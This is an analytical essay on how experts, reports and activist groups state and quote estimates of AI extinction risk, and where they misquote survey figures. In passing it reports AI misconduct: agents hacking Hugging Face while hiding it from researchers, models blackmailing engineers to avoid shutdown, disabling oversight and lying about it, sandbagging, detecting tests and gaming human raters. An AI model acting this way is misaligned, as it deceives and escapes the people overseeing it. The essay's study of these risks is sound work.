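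Hinton replies with a version of instrumental convergence, arguing that a machine with no desire to dominate may still take control because that helps it finish its task. He told the *Atlantic* that a moderately intelligent system asked to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way was to get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. That last point slightly supports LeCun. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton also points to language models that have tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but by Hinton's account they also worked out how to cooperate and hide what they were doing from the researchers.

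The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, draws a narrower conclusion from such incidents. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Newport argues that the agents that went wrong over the summer had hacking tools, models with their safeguards removed, few limits on their actions, and days to run without supervision. Like LeCun, he doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, but he thinks they could do enormous harm and that companies should stop racing to make this kind of system more powerful. A protester who expects extinction and a sceptic like Newport could campaign together for companies to stop.

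LeCun's first argument has held up less well than his second. AI has improved faster than forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about its limits, although success at mathematics is weak evidence of understanding the physical world. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the second argument, because people set the agents' task but failed to anticipate how the agents would pursue it. LeCun also has a stake in the dispute because he founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and would gain if they turned out to be a dead end.

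### What Altman and Amodei said, and when

ControlAI's page *Extinction from AI* quotes Sam Altman, without a date, as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman wrote this on his blog in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. He added that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone, so he was ranking AI by how bad it could get. The remark is hard to dismiss as marketing because he wasn't yet selling AI models. His more recent comments are vaguer. In 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

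Dario Amodei's best-known estimate comes from a 2023 podcast, where he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. The estimate covered both danger from the AI itself and the danger of people or nations misusing it or coming into conflict over it, so it is much broader than an estimate of extinction, and broader than one of loss of control. In 2025 he gave Axios the top of that range, 25 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites that figure.

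Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the definition matters. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that time. Amodei's range is closer to the second kind of estimate, so quoting it as a risk of extinction probably overstates how likely he thinks extinction is.

### The warnings of September 2026

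Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He posted on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days.

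Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe, and gave no probability. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, but he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

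The 10 per cent figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what people want. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". 凤凰网's report of the *Newsnight* interview credited the figure to Coxon, an easy mistake because the posts had spread together for two days.

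Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", Gaydio reported. He worried that AI would use its own abilities to build a more intelligent successor, and that this was happening faster than he and his colleagues had expected. A leaflet that quotes the 10 per cent without this qualification could lead readers to think that current chatbots might kill them.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. Christiano, who has worried about AI for many years, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

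On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The Axios report is more specific than the September posts because it concerns how existing models behave.

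### How much is inside knowledge worth?

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admits that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Inside knowledge is most useful on what unreleased models can do and how they behave in tests. Coxon, for instance, called it "just a daily fact" that models detect when someone is testing them. Employees were well placed to learn this long before outsiders. But an estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade also depends on how a future machine would behave and how governments would respond, and working at Anthropic gives a researcher no special insight into either.

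Critics again suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger for their own gain, as they had after the extinction statement. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public that November encouraged this suspicion. Kennedy notes that investors "piled in anyway," so Amodei's warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but this doesn't show that anyone meant the warnings to help it.

The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owned part of OpenAI. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but saying publicly that the company has no plan for its central problem seems unlikely to promote it. Financial interest could also discourage warnings, because employees with valuable shares have a reason to stay quiet. Coxon says senior people sound more sensible in the press than in private.

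Selection bias is a bigger problem than the insiders' money. Researchers who fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, just as they are more likely to attend a summit on existential risk. Marks's remark about senior staff may partly reflect who founded these companies and why. The press and social media then select which statements get attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had been saying much the same as Coxon for years without this attention. An employee who thinks the danger is small has little reason to resign over it, and a post saying so would be unlikely to get 150 million views.

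An anonymous survey of everyone at the companies would show whether Marks is right about his colleagues. If independent evaluators tested unreleased models, as Hinton wants, outsiders could check the claims about those models. In the week of Hubinger's post, Gaydio noted a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing.

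## Does the International AI Safety Report state a consensus?

The International AI Safety Report records agreement on what AI systems can do, but not on how likely people are to lose control of them. Both full editions contain the sentence "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly", and neither gives a probability. The report still treats loss of control as a danger worth preparing for, so it is good evidence that experts take it seriously.

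### Who writes the report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the report, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. The field was moving too fast for an annual report, so the team also issued two short updates in late 2025. One reported that three leading AI companies had added safeguards to new models after the companies' own testing left them unable to rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026.

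The report still goes out of date quickly. Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that did much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests. Bengio added a note about these results at the front. The second edition covers research published before December 2025, so its findings about "current" AI systems are now a year old.

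More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but a team of just over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on the full draft. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. The report recommends no policy, so neither supporters nor opponents of a pause can say it endorses their position.

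Thirty countries nominated someone to the 2025 panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All of those countries except the United States remained in 2026. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition but declined to support it. Its reason is unknown. The Commerce Department, whose official Saif Khan sat on the 2025 panel, did not answer when a reporter asked. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks earlier, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's contents.

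A campaigner can't present the 2026 findings as something the US government accepts, though its absence doesn't weaken the science. Even for the other 29, "backed by" is a little strong. Their governments nominated experts to comment on the text, which, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

### Loss of control in the two editions

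Each edition has a section on loss of control, and the central judgment hardly moved between them.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
| Worst outcome that some experts find credible | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |
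| AI systems of the time | Not capable of undermining human control | "Early signs" of the relevant capabilities, but too weak for loss of control |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | "Varies greatly": implausible, likely, or a modest chance | "Varies greatly": implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
| What loss of control would require | Capable systems that use their capabilities to undermine control | The same, plus people deploying them where they have the opportunity |
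| Probability | None | None |

The new definition is slightly wider. If people could regain control only by shutting down the internet for months, the path would be clear but extremely costly, which fits the 2026 wording better. The summary of the 2026 edition still uses the old phrase, so the writers probably didn't intend much of a change. Both sections are mainly about AI systems that actively undermine human control. The 2025 edition uses the term "passive" loss of control for a different problem, in which a society hands its decisions over to machines and gradually stops checking them.

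The International AI Safety Report describes the range of expert opinion on loss of control differently in its 2025 and 2026 editions, so it matters which one is quoted. The 2025 edition described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest chance but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition no longer listed a separate group that thinks it likely. This doesn't show that those experts had changed their minds or become fewer, because neither edition reports how many held each view. "Some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it, and surveys of AI researchers are a better source for those proportions.

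The 2025 section comes closest to a forecast. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that AI will gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that this is unlikely if progress is slower. This judgment covers only whether AI could escape control, not whether it would. The 2026 section has no equivalent.

The clearest statement of agreement on loss of control is a reassuring one. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says "experts agree" that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. The 2026 report reaches much the same conclusion about newer systems but does not repeat the phrase "experts agree".

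### What changed in the evidence

The 2025 International AI Safety Report reported only "modest" progress towards worrying capabilities. Its main new example was OpenAI's o1 model, which outside testers thought had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

The 2026 edition describes a longer list of experiments. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. During an evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the strange task might be a test. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, its developers may release it without discovering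 what it can do. This matters beyond loss of control because companies rely on such tests to check for every other dangerous capability too.

The International AI Safety Report also explains why an AI might act against its developers' wishes without anyone telling it to. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal, even though its training had seemed to be working perfectly. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model when people judged its answers correct. The model got better at convincing people but no better at answering correctly. Neither system was dangerous, but a much more capable one that had learned the wrong goal might resist people's attempts to correct it.

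All this is still a long way from an AI system that nobody can stop. The International AI Safety Report found that models showed the worrying behaviour mostly in laboratories, and that they usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers. An instruction to succeed "at all costs" also makes such behaviour more likely. At the end of 2025 agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before, but they lost track of longer ones. They also couldn't pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and a system would probably have to rent computers to copy itself and survive a shutdown.

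Yoshua Bengio told *Transformer* at the report's 2026 launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That fairly describes the experiments, but it doesn't show that the whole scenario has stopped being theoretical. The report, which he chairs, concedes that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a real loss of control.

### Is it a consensus assessment?

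The International AI Safety Report has the official mandate and the experts that a consensus assessment needs. It states some points of agreement, but on likelihood it mainly describes a dispute, and it has no consistent way of expressing confidence.

In its climate assessments, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its confidence and, where it can, also uses fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. Readers can't convert "some experts" or "plausible" into a number in the same way.

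The contributors never claimed to have settled the questions that the report covers. In 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and hoped that the report would help the world move towards greater consensus. The 2025 disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of the chair. In 2026 the writers found "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. But the only belief that the introduction attributes to all the contributors is the uncontroversial one that open scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

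One could argue that agreeing on how to describe a disagreement is a useful kind of consensus. A large and varied group of experts worked on the report, which records that some of their colleagues find extinction a credible outcome, so an opponent can't reasonably dismiss the worry as one that only protesters and science-fiction readers have. But it also records that other experts think loss of control will never happen, because machines will never become capable enough or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A protester can therefore cite the report to support "experts take this seriously", but the claim that "experts agree this is likely" contradicts it.

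The agreed findings are useful to protesters even without a probability estimate. The 2026 edition describes the alignment of AI systems with human intentions as "an open scientific problem". It warns that competition pressures companies to spend less on safeguards, and that managing a potential loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation". Someone can accept all of these findings and still oppose a pause. The report also warns that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. It calls this the "evidence dilemma" and leaves it to governments to resolve.

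An official estimate of the probability of human extinction, such as "10 per cent", would have given a guess more authority than it deserved, and newspapers would have focused on it. The writers did work with the Forecasting Research Institute on predictions of what AI will be able to do by 2030, but a forecast of a test score can be checked within a few years, unlike a forecast of human extinction. The report could still have given the range of published estimates and the question each one answered, which would have told readers more than "varies greatly" does. It lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future AI capabilities and behaviour as a gap in the evidence.

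### Objections to its scope, authors and chair

The report says openly that it covers risks and does not try to weigh them against AI's benefits. This limits what anyone can conclude from it, since a government deciding on a pause would also need to know what it was giving up. The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Researchers who complained that the extinction statement distracted people from present harms have some reason to make the same complaint about this edition. The report justifies its narrower scope by saying that other bodies cover those subjects and that policymakers most need help where the science is least certain. It also keeps chapters on several harms that people already suffer, including scams, fake sexual images and dependence on AI companions.

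Some of the writers work for organisations that exist to study the dangers of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI, and people who fear AI are more likely to take such jobs. But the contributors held a range of views. Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the extinction statement, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, were senior advisers to both editions. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Their involvement doesn't prove that they approved of the pages on loss of control, because advisers comment and the lead writers and chair decide. But it does mean that some very critical readers had a chance to challenge the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed the 2026 edition, so a protester could just as easily suspect that the companies had softened it.

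The most serious objection is that Bengio, who has the final say over the report, also campaigns on its subject. The 2026 section on loss of control mentions building AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals as one of several promising lines of research. Bengio proposed this approach himself and runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on it. Choosing a chair with no stake in any of the remedies would have been easier to defend.

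Bengio's opinions do not seem to have taken over the report he chairs. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 per cent. The report gives no figure, describes the sceptics' reasons and concludes that the AI systems of the time did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement about what AI safety research should study, not about how likely a disaster is. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore in April 2025 and drew up a list of research priorities, and a second version followed in July 2026. The 2025 list covers measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after their release. Somebody who put the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand could endorse the entire list, much as they could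 have signed the extinction statement.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is closer to a climate panel for AI than the report is. Its 40 members serve as individuals and not for their governments, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists without prescribing policy. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, which is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophes.

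The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July 2026, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to UN (2026). The panel states that the preliminary report's contents "represent a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". This is a stronger commitment than contributors to the International AI Safety Report have to make.

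The UN panel is also blunter about the danger. It finds that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current methods of oversight can't manage this adequately. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But it gives no probability either. A risk can grow significantly and still be small, so a protester can cite the panel to show that the risk is growing, but not to show how large it is. The panel also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeatedly, so the two are not fully independent.

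The co-chairs went further in their own remarks, which the forty experts did not sign. Ressa said in the UN announcement that the risks "to our species" were too high. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it became more capable.

Two critics have questioned whether the panel can keep science and politics apart. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority if they neglect the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. This omission matters particularly for "loss of control", a phrase that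 can make an accident sound like something a machine did by itself, when a company chose to build the machine and connect it to the internet.

Since then the panel has published short briefs on single subjects, including one in November on how countries can build up their ability to use AI. The most important for protesters is the first, published on 21 September, on the attack OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in the summer. The UN's announcement of that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on what it would take for people to lose control: an AI system whose goal conflicts with what they want, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that give it the chance. In February, the 2026 International AI Safety Report had listed nearly the same three factors and found that AI systems weren't yet capable enough. Bengio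 said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The immediate lesson the panel draws from the attack is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which partly answers Salvaggio. Its graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better security would have stopped this attack but might not stop a more capable agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

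The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and it uses the term more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. For the panel, loss of control means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, which could include a short incident that people manage to end. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents may well have met the panel's definition for a time, but people stopped them, so the attack was not the kind of disaster on which that report found expert opinion so divided.

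## Do activist groups quote these sources accurately?

AI protest groups usually copy numbers and quotations correctly, but they often misdescribe what a number measures or whose opinion is being reported. The worst errors are in Stop AI's press releases. PauseAI is more careful. ControlAI exaggerates the extinction statement in a paraphrase but prints the full text below it. Journalists and sceptics have misread the same surveys, sometimes making researchers look less worried than they are. These examples come from a few press releases and web pages, so they illustrate which mistakes are easy to make but don't establish how common misquotation is or whether activists do it more than others.

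### Stop AI's 19 per cent

Two days before a protest at OpenAI's office in April 2025, Stop AI (2025) announced that 2,778 published AI researchers had estimated that "building AGI carries a 19% chance of causing human extinction". It repeated the sentence in another press release on 24 July. Both releases have a footnote giving the page and table of the AI Impacts survey where the figure appears.

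| What Stop AI wrote | What the survey's table reports |
|---|---|
| 19% | The highest of three means (the others were 16.2% and 14.4%) |
| No median | A median of 10% on this question and 5% on the other two |
| 2,778 researchers | 661 researchers answered this question |
| Human extinction | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| Building AGI | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems |

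The wrong number of researchers matters least of these errors, though it looks like the worst. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 661 people who answered this one should resemble the rest. Grace and colleagues report that those 661 answers had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 26 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of 661 gives a standard error of about one point, so the mean would probably have been within two points of 19.4 per cent if everyone had answered this question. Stop AI could also have used nearly everyone's answers, since 2,637 people answered one of the three questions, with an overall mean of about 16.6 per cent.

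Leaving out the median is more misleading. Most readers of Stop AI's sentence will assume that a typical researcher puts the chance at nearly one in five, but at least half of the people who answered this question put it at 10 per cent or less.

Dropping disempowerment is more serious still, because it misstates what the researchers were forecasting. Someone who answered 20 per cent could have meant 1 per cent for extinction and 19 per cent for a world in which people survive without any power. Both releases have the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", but the survey doesn't show how likely researchers thought that was. AI Impacts is partly to blame, because its caption for the table that Stop AI cites describes the answers as estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction", and its press release shortened the outcome in the same way. But the table also gives the full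 wording of each question, so Stop AI could have seen what was missing.

The switch to "building AGI" may weaken Stop AI's case. Respondents to the survey question did not have to assume that anyone will build AGI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people ever build AGI, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster if they do. That researcher would answer 10 per cent, which understates the danger of building it.

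Stop AI could have reported the figures accurately in a slightly longer sentence. In 2023, AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 14 to 19 per cent, and their median estimate was 5 to 10 per cent. Stop AI's next sentence argues that developers must prove their technology safe because extinction can't be undone. That argument is about as strong at 5 per cent as at 19, so Stop AI gained little from the higher figure and gave its opponents an easy rebuttal.

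The same releases quote Sam Altman twice. The first quotation, that AI could mean "lights out for all of us", keeps his qualification that this is the worst case. In the second, he says that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. The footnote links to the AI Impacts survey, which covers other people's forecasts and is not a source for Altman's remark. The previous October, a Stop AI organiser had described the remark as Altman's "signature joke". In April, Stop AI gave it as a reason not to trust him to share the money from AGI fairly.

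The releases also attribute two 50 per cent estimates to Geoffrey Hinton without mentioning the 10 to 20 per cent that he usually gives.

### The correction of October 2024

Stop AI had used a different range six months earlier. In a press release for a sit-in at OpenAI on 21 October 2024, it wrote that AI experts "have said in polls" that building AGI has a 14 to 30 per cent chance of causing human extinction. A week before the sit-in, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, published the release with his own comments as *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He explained that a colleague had taken the 14 per cent from the AI Impacts survey and the 30 per cent from a much smaller one, and that the two should not be combined into one range.

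Ellen first called both figures medians. A reader objected that the AI Impacts median was 5 per cent and accused the group of lying. Ellen checked the paper, found that 14.4 per cent was the mean, publicly admitted his mistake and corrected the post. He added that combining a mean with a median made the range even worse than he had thought.

The 30 per cent at the upper end of Stop AI's range came from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The question that produced the figure asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. This is much broader than extinction, which the question did not mention. One respondent pointed out that the wording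 might include a future far better than the present that could have been better still. Individual answers ranged from 2 per cent to 96 per cent, and Bensinger advised against drawing strong conclusions from them.

Ellen thought that asking people for their p(doom) was a "lousy epistemic process" and preferred to examine arguments. The release did offer an argument, but it also put the probability of extinction from AGI at more than 99 per cent. Stop AI presented this figure as its own, so it was not a misquotation. But it conflicted with the polls, and anyone who trusts the experts' estimates of 14 to 30 per cent has a reason to doubt it. One reader warned that people would check and find that only a "fringe minority" believed the figure, even among those worried about AI. Another replied that few people seem to check, and that climate groups had succeeded while going beyond what scientists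 said. Ellen broadly accepted the first reader's criticism.

By April 2025 Stop AI had dropped both the mixed range and the 99 per cent figure, and had added the footnote that lets readers check its claim. It had also switched from the lowest of the survey's three means to the highest. Ellen's correction seems to have stopped the group from combining surveys, but not from choosing the figure that suited it.

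In November 2025 Stop AI claimed that a "majority of experts" agree there is a significant risk of extinction. Whether the AI Impacts survey supports this depends largely on what counts as significant. If 5 per cent is enough, a majority of respondents did see a significant risk, provided that disempowerment counts as well as extinction. If the threshold is 10 per cent, a majority (51 per cent) reached it on only one of the four questions, and the share on the others was between 38 and 47 per cent. The word "agree" is misleading at either threshold, because among respondents who gave at least 5 per cent, some gave 5 and others 80.

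### PauseAI's lists and leaflets

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* is much more careful. It gives estimates from 22 named people and several surveys, and warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon. It gives the mean from AI researchers in 2023 but notes that the medians were 5 to 10 per cent, and it warns that a survey of AI engineers may have used a flawed method. It gives both Hinton's earlier 10 per cent and his "Kinda 50-50", and says that the second was about good outcomes for humanity. The list also includes the superforecasters, and LeCun, who thinks doom is less likely than an asteroid strike.

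The list still makes the danger look better established than it is. LeCun is the only one of the 22 known for dismissing the danger, probably in part because people who think the risk is negligible seldom publish an estimate. PauseAI also ranks the estimates alongside risks such as Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumping. The one-in-six chance of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette is calculated from the number of chambers. Placing Dario Amodei's guess next to it makes the guess look like the same kind of number.

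PauseAI's page on surveys is less consistent. It gives both the mean (14 per cent) and the median (5 per cent) for 2022, but only means for 2023, ranging from 14 to 19.4 per cent. It notes that these vary with the wording of the question, which makes it more honest than Stop AI's single figure, but without a 2023 median readers can't tell that the typical answer hardly changed. The medians appear elsewhere on PauseAI's website, so the omission was probably careless rather than deliberate. The page also reports Bensinger's medians of 20 and 30 per cent, attributes them to safety researchers, and mentions the "huge variation" in their answers, which Stop AI's range concealed.

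PauseAI admits in its flyer that experts have not reached complete consensus, and it names LeCun as a dissenter. But it also claims that "the CEOs of every major AI company" have warned of the risk, and cites the extinction statement as proof. Meta's leaders did not sign that statement, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

For a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, PauseAI (2024) wrote that "Hundreds of scientists are warning that this could cause the end of humanity". This uses the extinction statement loosely but fairly, because "could" does not specify a probability. PauseAI was wrong to add that "This is why" more than 33,000 people signed the pause letter, which came out two months before the extinction statement and does not mention extinction.

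PauseAI handled its quotation from Altman on the same page better. Altman had said that people should put the brakes on AI if it was improving "in ways that we don't fully understand". PauseAI kept the "if" and argued separately that the condition had been met, so readers can reject the argument without doubting the quotation. Its evidence was that Altman had called predicting a model's abilities a "fun guessing game".

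### ControlAI and the book's page of experts

The headline of ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* also calls that risk "on par with nuclear war", but the signers of the extinction statement compared the two only as priorities. ControlAI prints the full statement just below the headline, so an attentive reader can spot the difference. The Center for AI Safety had already made the same exaggeration in its own press release.

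On its page about what experts mean by extinction, ControlAI writes that "experts really do mean that everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die" from superintelligence. Many signers surely do mean that, but the extinction statement does not mention superintelligence, and Bruce Schneier signed it without believing that AI posed any risk of extinction. The page then quotes "CEOs of the biggest AI companies" on their ambitions and on the danger. It quotes one of them, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, only on his plans to build superintelligence, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that he had signed the statement too.

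ControlAI quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent word for word, but puts it on a page headed "Extinction from AI", although the estimate covered much more than extinction.

One paraphrase on the page does not match its supporting quotation. ControlAI writes that some experts are "recommending" cyberattacks and preventive strikes on data centres. The quoted passage, attributed to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is a warning that some leaders "may contemplate" such strikes, and it describes physical attacks as "likely unnecessary".

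ControlAI also writes that "many experts" believe superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and quotes three people in support. The shift in researchers' forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys would have been better evidence of a change in opinion, though even the 2023 forecast put the even-odds date at 2047.

If Anyone Builds It begins its page of expert quotations with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which 48 per cent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. The figure is correct, and the page keeps the survey's wording, which gives extinction only as an example. But by the time the book came out in 2025, AI Impacts had repeated the question with nearly five times as many people, and the share had fallen to 38 per cent. The page also describes the 738 respondents as "attendees" of two conferences, when AI Impacts had contacted people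 who published there, and only 559 of the respondents answered this question.

All eleven people quoted on the page signed the extinction statement. The page mentions LeCun only as sharing the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and omits that he disagrees with them. It gives a year for every quotation, which ControlAI does not, and keeps Shane Legg's admission that nobody has a good estimate. It also corrects Hinton for exaggerating how certain Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors, is of disaster. The most misleading quotation is Hinton's "more than 50 percent", which the page cuts off before his considered answer of 10 to 20 per cent.

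A long footnote on the page criticises the practice of giving a p(doom). A person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't, and a bare percentage doesn't show which. If readers assume the first when most experts mean the second, they may give up on preventing an avoidable catastrophe. That is a good reason to be wary of the numbers, but the page still uses them to alarm its readers.

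### The report that the campaign texts leave out

None of these campaign texts cites the International AI Safety Report. Most of PauseAI's predate it, but both of Stop AI's 2025 releases came out after the first full edition. The further reading list at the end of ControlAI's page includes a scenario about the near future and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but not the report. In March 2026, a month after the second edition, ControlAI was still introducing its mission by citing Nobel Prize winners, top AI experts and chief executives.

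The omission is understandable, since the report gives no probability and found that AI systems could not yet escape human control. In September, Axios cited the 2026 edition for that finding when explaining to worried readers why doomsday was not yet possible. A campaigner could fairly respond with the report's finding that some experts consider loss of control likely enough to deserve attention. Quoting either finding alone would be accurate, but it would give readers only half of the report's view.

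### Journalists and sceptics make the same mistakes

Grace (2023) warned in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that a median of 5 per cent does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster, which "would be much less alarming". At least one news report later made this mistake.

Other reporters confused the questions or the averages. In January 2024 Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment, as Stop AI later did, and described the 5 per cent as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, twice that figure. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5 per cent the "mean prediction", but the means were about three times as high.

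IFLScience also got a result wrong by faithfully repeating an error in the original paper. Grace and colleagues wrote that up to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment. That can't be right, because the median answer was exactly 10 per cent, so no more than half can have answered above it. Elsewhere they correctly wrote "at least" 10 per cent. The difference matters because many respondents chose round numbers.

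A New York Times article inflated the number of respondents before Stop AI did. As Sundin pointed out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, it attributed the answers of 162 people in the 2022 survey to "over 700 top academics". But the 162 were a random sample of the larger group, and when AI Impacts put the same question to 661 people a year later, again about half gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The better objection is that the question also covered outcomes other than AI killing everyone.

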